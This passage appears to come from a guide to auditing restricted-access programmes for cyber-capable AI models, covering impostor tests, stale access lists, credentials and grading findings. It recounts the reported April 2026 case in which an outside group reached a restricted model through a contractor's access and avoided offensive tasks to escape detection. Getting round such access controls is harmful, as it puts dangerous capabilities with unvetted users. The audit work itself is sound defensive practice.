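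An auditor can test access to a separate model, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, with a harmless question. Testing access to restricted capabilities in a general model requires a request that the standard safeguards would block, which might produce something dangerous if it succeeded. The developer could solve this by adding a harmless test phrase to the list of things its standard safeguards refuse. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file in a similar way to check that their scanners work. The auditor would have to confirm that the same entitlement setting controls both the test phrase and real restricted requests.

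The auditor should also send each request from an approved test account, where it should succeed. Otherwise, a mistyped model name could make every request fail, and the auditor could mistake those failures for evidence that the controls work.

If an unapproved account gains access, the auditor should stop using that route and tell the developer the same day. The developer can then close the route and search its logs for anyone else who used it.

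### What a few trials can show

A single approved impostor proves that the process has a weakness. Showing that the process is strong takes far more trials.

Suppose the reviewers refuse all ten impostors. If they normally approved 26% of such applicants, the chance of ten refusals in a row would still be 0.74^10, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore say only that the approval rate is below about 26%. More refusals lower this limit slowly:

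| Impostors, all refused | Highest approval rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these limits hold only if the applications are independent. Ten refusals by one unusually careful reviewer are weak evidence of how her colleagues would decide. The limits also apply only to impostors like the ones in the test. Reviewers who catch ten applications with missing documents might miss a well-prepared company with a hidden owner.

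Dividing ten impostors among three levels of plausibility leaves only three or four at each level. If the regulator can send only ten, it may do better to make most of them the kind it worries about most. Ten honest applicants are also too few to measure wrongful refusals precisely. Even if all ten were approved, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

One approval doesn't give a precise rate either. GAO got one licence from three applications in its second round. If the applications were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO had good evidence that an official could fail to examine an empty office properly, but little evidence of how often this happened.

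An auditor can easily send thousands of requests from unapproved accounts, but repeating the same request adds little. Three hundred identical requests from one account are closer to one trial than to 300. The auditor learns more by varying the accounts and routes, and by repeating the test after software updates.

### Reporting and retesting

The auditor should privately explain each wrong decision to the developer and allow time to fix the cause before publishing the results. Edison and colleagues waited more than 90 days after notifying the DNA suppliers. Findley's team destroyed the information that identified individual firms so that nobody could punish the firms for their answers.

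Publishing the name of a developer with weak controls could also help an impostor decide where to apply. IFP warns that even a public list of the DNA suppliers that screen their orders would show attackers which ones to avoid. Removing the names may not help much when only a few AI companies run these programmes, so the details of a weakness should stay private until the developer has fixed it.

The auditor should then test the same weakness with new applicants. The regulator should also hold competing developers to the same standard. Otherwise, a developer that starts phoning every referee could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

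## Find and correct the ways the list falls out of date

An access list can be accurate on the day of an audit and wrong a month later, because people change jobs and companies change owners, often without telling the developer. Access list drift is the growing difference between the parties who were approved and the parties who actually have access.

These small changes add up. Suppose a developer has 9,000 users across 120 approved customers, with 75 users each. If 15% of them leave or change jobs in a year, and their employers promptly remove nine out of ten of those, 135 people still end the year with access they should have lost.

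Comparing approvals with live accounts finds only some of the outdated entries. If a new owner buys an approved firm, the approval and the account still match, even though the developer never considered that owner. The auditor also has to look for changes that don't appear in the developer's records.

### People who leave or change jobs

The clearest evidence that a customer's employee has left but kept her access is a sign-in after her last day. An account unused for two months is weaker evidence, because its owner may be on leave.

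The best correction is to connect each account to the employer's staff directory, so that it closes when the personnel department removes the employee. This may not cover people who joined earlier. OpenAI advises administrators who manage access through a directory to turn off automatic account creation, but adds that this doesn't remove existing workspace members. Someone has to check those members against the directory separately.

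Individual approvals are harder to correct, because an employer can't close an employee's personal account. Individual Daybreak users need Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI doesn't offer for accounts that an employer manages. In a forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user with access through a work address reported that OpenAI's support staff had suggested using a personal one. If that user changed jobs, the approval would stay with the personal account. This is a problem when the user's stated purpose was to protect an employer's systems, though not when the user is an independent researcher. The developer should ask individual users to say whose systems they work on, and ask again every few months.

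A move within a company can also end someone's right to access. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported in June that JPMorgan Chase had cut off access to Anthropic's models for its staff in Hong Kong. An analyst who later transferred there from New York might keep her access unless the bank tied it to her location. An auditor can find such cases by comparing each user's current department and office with those she had when she got access.

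### Contractors and the April 2026 case

The best-documented failure involving a contractor began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

A small private online group began using the model that day. One member's access as an employee of a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models helped the group get in, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group had had access for at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted on 23 April, in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that the group still had access according to Bloomberg.

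Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, so it may have learned of the problem from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's systems. But VKTR, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any findings since.

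The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group described its motive as curiosity. SiliconANGLE adds that the group had reportedly stayed away from offensive tasks to avoid detection. An auditor shouldn't rely on either account without reading the logs. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which an auditor would need to check separately.

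These reports don't make clear whether the contractor's employee was supposed to have Mythos Preview. If so, the main fault was that an authorised person let others in. If not, somebody had allowed a contractor's existing access to extend to a new model. An auditor would have to find out which, because training the contractor's staff not to share access wouldn't fix the second fault.

The Next Web attributes the incident to the vendor's controls being weaker than those Anthropic applies to its own systems. A developer can narrow this gap by holding vendors to the same security requirements as approved customers. Each vendor employee should have a named account that closes when the contract ends, and no vendor account should have access to a new model until someone at the developer specifically allows it. The auditor can then compare the accounts with the contracts and the vendor's staff list,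 and check for any account used from several places.

### New owners

When a company with an approved account is bought, the account may keep working while the people in charge of it change. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Accenture was acquiring Dragos, an industrial-security company with access to Mythos Preview. Nothing suggests that either company did anything wrong, but a reviewer would have had to decide whether the approval still held under the new owner and whether it covered any Accenture staff. These questions became more delicate in September, when Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models.

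Technical limits on an approval only partly help. Anthropic (2026) reminded an approved customer in September that approval doesn't carry over to another organisation, so a company that buys the customer can't use the approval in its own account. But the buyer may still be able to add its own staff to the customer's existing account.

When a customer is sold, the traces include a new email domain, a new administrator and a change in the company register. The developer should require customers to report a planned change of control before it happens, and should then repeat the ownership check. If the buyer would not have qualified, access should end on the day the sale closes. Otherwise, the old team could keep its access while a reviewer decides whether to add anyone from the buyer.

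### Shared, leaked and resold credentials

The more people have access, the more likely it is that one of them will share it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies had probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable. A rough calculation supports this. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

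1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

A credential that several people share may be active in two distant cities at once, or stay in use while its owner is on holiday. A leaked key may appear in published code. Resale can also involve fraudulent accounts, in which case the auditor has to look for links between customers as well as unusual behaviour by any one of them.

The developer should revoke the credential, then review everything done with it since the customer last knew that only its own staff had it. Changing the password alone isn't enough, because the outsider may still be signed in or may have created another key.

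Short-lived credentials limit the damage a stolen key can do before anyone notices the theft. If someone copies a seven-day key at a random point in its life, it works for another three and a half days on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day key. A key with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* describes records that include each administrator key's creation and expiry dates, and the expiry date can be empty. An auditor can search for empty expiry dates and ask why those keys need to be permanent.

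Replacing credentials often doesn't help if the outsider controls the program that requests them, because that program will keep getting new ones. It also doesn't stop a former employee who can still sign in and create a key. Whoever issues the replacement has to check that the user is still entitled to it.

### Temporary exceptions

A developer might give three outside specialists access on a Saturday to help a hospital under attack, and plan to remove them on Monday. If the attack lasts until Wednesday and the employee who made the exception then goes on holiday, the specialists could still have access in March because nobody was assigned to end it.

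An exception with no end date, or one that staff have extended several times, is a sign that the list is out of date. The auditor should review exceptions from oldest to newest. Each should have an owner and a date on which the system removes it automatically. Someone other than the person who granted the exception should decide whether to extend it.

Developers also extend deadlines for whole groups. In August, OpenAI gave individual Daybreak users until 1 September to add a hardware security key, but its later instructions gave existing users until 1 October. The extension may have been reasonable, since users need time to buy the keys. But in mid-September, an auditor using the old deadline would wrongly report users without a key as overdue, so the developer needs to record who approved the change and when. If a deadline keeps moving, the auditor should report that the security requirement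 is not yet in force.

### New models and old lists

Approval for one model can turn into approval for a more capable one. In August, OpenAI let API customers request a model by a fixed name, `gpt-daybreak-red`, which then pointed to GPT-5.6 Cyber. If a developer points such a name to a stronger model, every customer who uses the name gets that model without a new approval decision.

OpenAI puts some limits on this inheritance. GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval, and OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on newer general models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, for customers with only Blue access. Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models "starting with" particular versions, which suggests that later versions join automatically. Automatic inclusion saves customers from reapplying every few weeks. But before each release, someone should decide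 whether the evidence that justified access to the old model is enough for the new one, and the auditor should ask to see that decision.

A restriction on a new model can also leave access to an older one in place. The US order of 12 June did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. A week later, Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reported that Dragos and the network company Cisco had confirmed they still had Preview after the order. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. Heise online reported that Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg about the companies that kept access.

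Constantin concludes that access followed the export rule rather than merit. That explains why ENISA lost access if it had been using Mythos 5. If it had been using Preview, someone removed more access than the letter seems to have required, perhaps out of caution. An auditor would need ENISA's entitlement history and the instruction to remove its access to tell which happened.

An audit would find that the restriction did not cover Preview, an older model with some of the same dangerous abilities, so Dragos and Cisco did not breach the order merely by keeping it. A regulator that wants to restrict an ability should list every model version that has it, including previews and test copies. The developer can then check each version against the list.

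### Migrations and defaults

When a customer moves to a new account, access to the old one may remain. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells customers to confirm whether OpenAI should remove the old setup, reverse it or leave it alone. It also tells them to treat the new setup as not ready while a removal is pending. This rule is sensible because people tend to lose interest in the old account once the new one works.

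OpenAI added an explicit Daybreak control to version 0.163.0 of Codex's command-line program, but earlier supported models keep their previous behaviour in workflows fixed to older versions. An automated job that nobody has updated might therefore run with reduced safeguards even if nobody has turned on the new control.

The auditor should look for parties with two active setups, and for requests from an old setup after the planned switch to the new one. Every migration needs a closing date for the old setup. The day after that date, a request with the old credential should fail.

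Restoring access after a shutdown, as Anthropic did in July, carries a similar risk. If a developer restores accounts from a copy saved before the shutdown, it may give access to people whose approval has since ended. It should check the copy against current approvals before restoring any access.

Default settings can make the list out of date even if nobody changes roles. On an approved Claude Team plan, for example, every new employee who joins the plan gets Defense Access. OpenAI's business customers can avoid this by following OpenAI's instructions to workspace owners, which are to leave Daybreak off in the default settings and enable it for chosen roles. An owner who leaves the default on would give access to future employees as well as current ones.

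An entitled group that grows as fast as the company's whole workforce is a simple sign that the list is out of date. The customer can correct this by assigning access to a security role. If the customer's plan doesn't allow that, the developer can either require a plan that does, or openly decide that the whole workforce may have access and review that decision when the company grows by, say, 20%.

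### When OpenAI corrected its own list

On 19 August 2026, several individual users reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. One said OpenAI had approved their access on 11 August, and another reported losing access after a day. Several said they had received no warning and that the programme's page had returned to the start of the application.

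In a reply, someone who appears to work for OpenAI blamed a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and said OpenAI had emailed them instructions. OpenAI later apologised for the fault in its verification process, but didn't describe the fault or say how many users it affected.

Some users then couldn't get back in. One wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that after more than a month of approved access, the new check had found the account ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier result or change the new one. Others reported that they passed the identity check but their applications still failed, and that they couldn't start again after three attempts. OpenAI's instructions at the time allowed no retries or appeals. By November, OpenAI said the system might offer another attempt.

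These reports come from people who chose to post on a forum, so they can't show how often the new check failed or whether everyone who failed it deserved access. If the original fault had let unqualified people through, some of the failures were correct. The auditor would need to examine the old and new decisions for every affected account, including those of people who never reapplied.

OpenAI had good reason to remove approvals it could no longer rely on, but correcting an access list carelessly can lock out the defenders the programme is meant to help. It would have been better to test the new application route on a few affected accounts first, and to have a person review cases where the old and new results disagreed.

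### Make access end unless someone renews it

Giving each approval an end date limits how long an unnoticed error can last. If a user leaves at a random time during a 12-month approval and nobody reports it, her access lasts another six months on average. With a three-month approval, the average is about six weeks. Shorter approvals mean more work for reviewers, so a developer might approve access for three months if it covers power-grid attacks and for a year if it covers only ordinary defensive work.

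Anthropic's public guide to the Cyber Verification Program mentions no expiry date or regular renewal. Anthropic reserves the right to review or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company with access could be sold or lose a tester without any such violation, so this right doesn't replace an expiry date. Individual Daybreak access depends partly on conditions that OpenAI can check automatically. A user reported in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had removed access on 7 July because the account no longer had an eligible paid plan.

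At each renewal, someone should confirm that every party and user still needs access, a step called recertification. This easily turns into automatic approval. A manager who removes a colleague by mistake will hear about it within the hour, but may never find out about a former colleague left on the list. With 75 names to check and other work waiting, many managers will approve them all.

An auditor can look in the records for signs that managers confirm access without checking it. A manager who confirmed access for 75 people in two minutes probably didn't check them. If a tenth of the team left during the year and the manager removed nobody, either another process had already removed them or the review failed. With the company's permission, the auditor can also add a few harmless test accounts under the names of former staff and see whether the manager removes them.

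The review works better if the manager has to give a current reason for each user's access and can see each user's job and date of last use. If the manager gives no answer for a user, that user should lose access on the renewal date. To avoid cutting off a team while it is responding to an attack, the developer should send reminders a month ahead and allow one short extension with a fixed end date.

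Seat caps would help more if they were closer to the size of the team. A 14-person team with a cap of 75 could accumulate 61 forgotten accounts without exceeding it. Anthropic already asks in-house red teams for their approximate headcount, so it could set this team's cap at 16. The manager would then soon have to remove people who had left to make room for new staff.

Alerts can catch changes between reviews. Useful triggers include a new administrator, a change in the company register, and a sudden rise in the number of users. Each alert needs a named person to deal with it and a deadline, so that the developer acts on the warning instead of just recording it. An auditor can test this by making a harmless change to a test account and timing the response.

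### Grade each finding and respond to it

A former tester's unused account and a stranger's access to Mythos are both failures, but they call for different responses. An auditor could give each finding one to three points on four measures:

| Measure | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An approved party's employee outside the approved team | A former employee or contractor | An outsider, or someone the developer can't reliably identify |
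| Duration | Less than a day | One to seven days | More than seven days, or unknown |
| Capability | Reduced safeguards for defensive work | Offensive security work | The developer's most dangerous restricted capability |
| Evidence of use | Complete logs show no use | Use without known harm, or incomplete logs | Harmful use |

A finding that totals 4 to 6 points is minor, 7 to 9 is serious, and 10 to 12 is critical. Harmful use should make a finding critical whatever its total. The points are a rough guide, since there is no proof that an extra week of access matters as much as a more dangerous model. They are mainly meant to get different auditors to give similar ratings and explain any departure from the scale.

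Two of the 2026 cases would score as follows, based on what is public:

| Measure | Mythos Preview, April | Daybreak Blue, August |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 3: members of an outside group | 3: OpenAI could no longer rely on their verification |
| Duration | 3: at least two weeks | 3: more than a month for one user |
| Capability | 3: Anthropic's most restricted model at the time | 1: reduced safeguards for defensive work |
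| Evidence of use | 2: regular use, with no reported attacks | 2: regular use, with no reported harm |
| Total | 11: critical | 9: serious |

For a critical finding like the April case, the developer should close the route within an hour and preserve the logs before they're deleted. It should tell the regulator within a day, even if it doesn't yet know how the outsiders got in. It then has to read their sessions, find out what they saved, warn the owners of any systems they targeted, and check other vendors with similar access. The auditor should confirm that the old credentials no longer work before the developer restores the vendor's access.

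The August score is based on the assumption that the fault let people be approved without reliable checks. If OpenAI's records show that a user met every requirement all along, the auditor should drop the finding for that user. For the others, OpenAI should suspend access promptly, offer a new check that works, and search the logs of anyone who fails it or doesn't reapply. It should report the number of affected accounts to the regulator within a week.

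The scale covers only access that people shouldn't have had. The auditor should separately count the qualified users who lost access and record how long they waited to get it back.

For a minor finding, the developer can close the account within a working day and include the finding in the next regular report. It should still look for other accounts with the same cause. If one former employee kept access because a customer's directory connection had failed, everyone who has left that customer since the failure may have kept access too.
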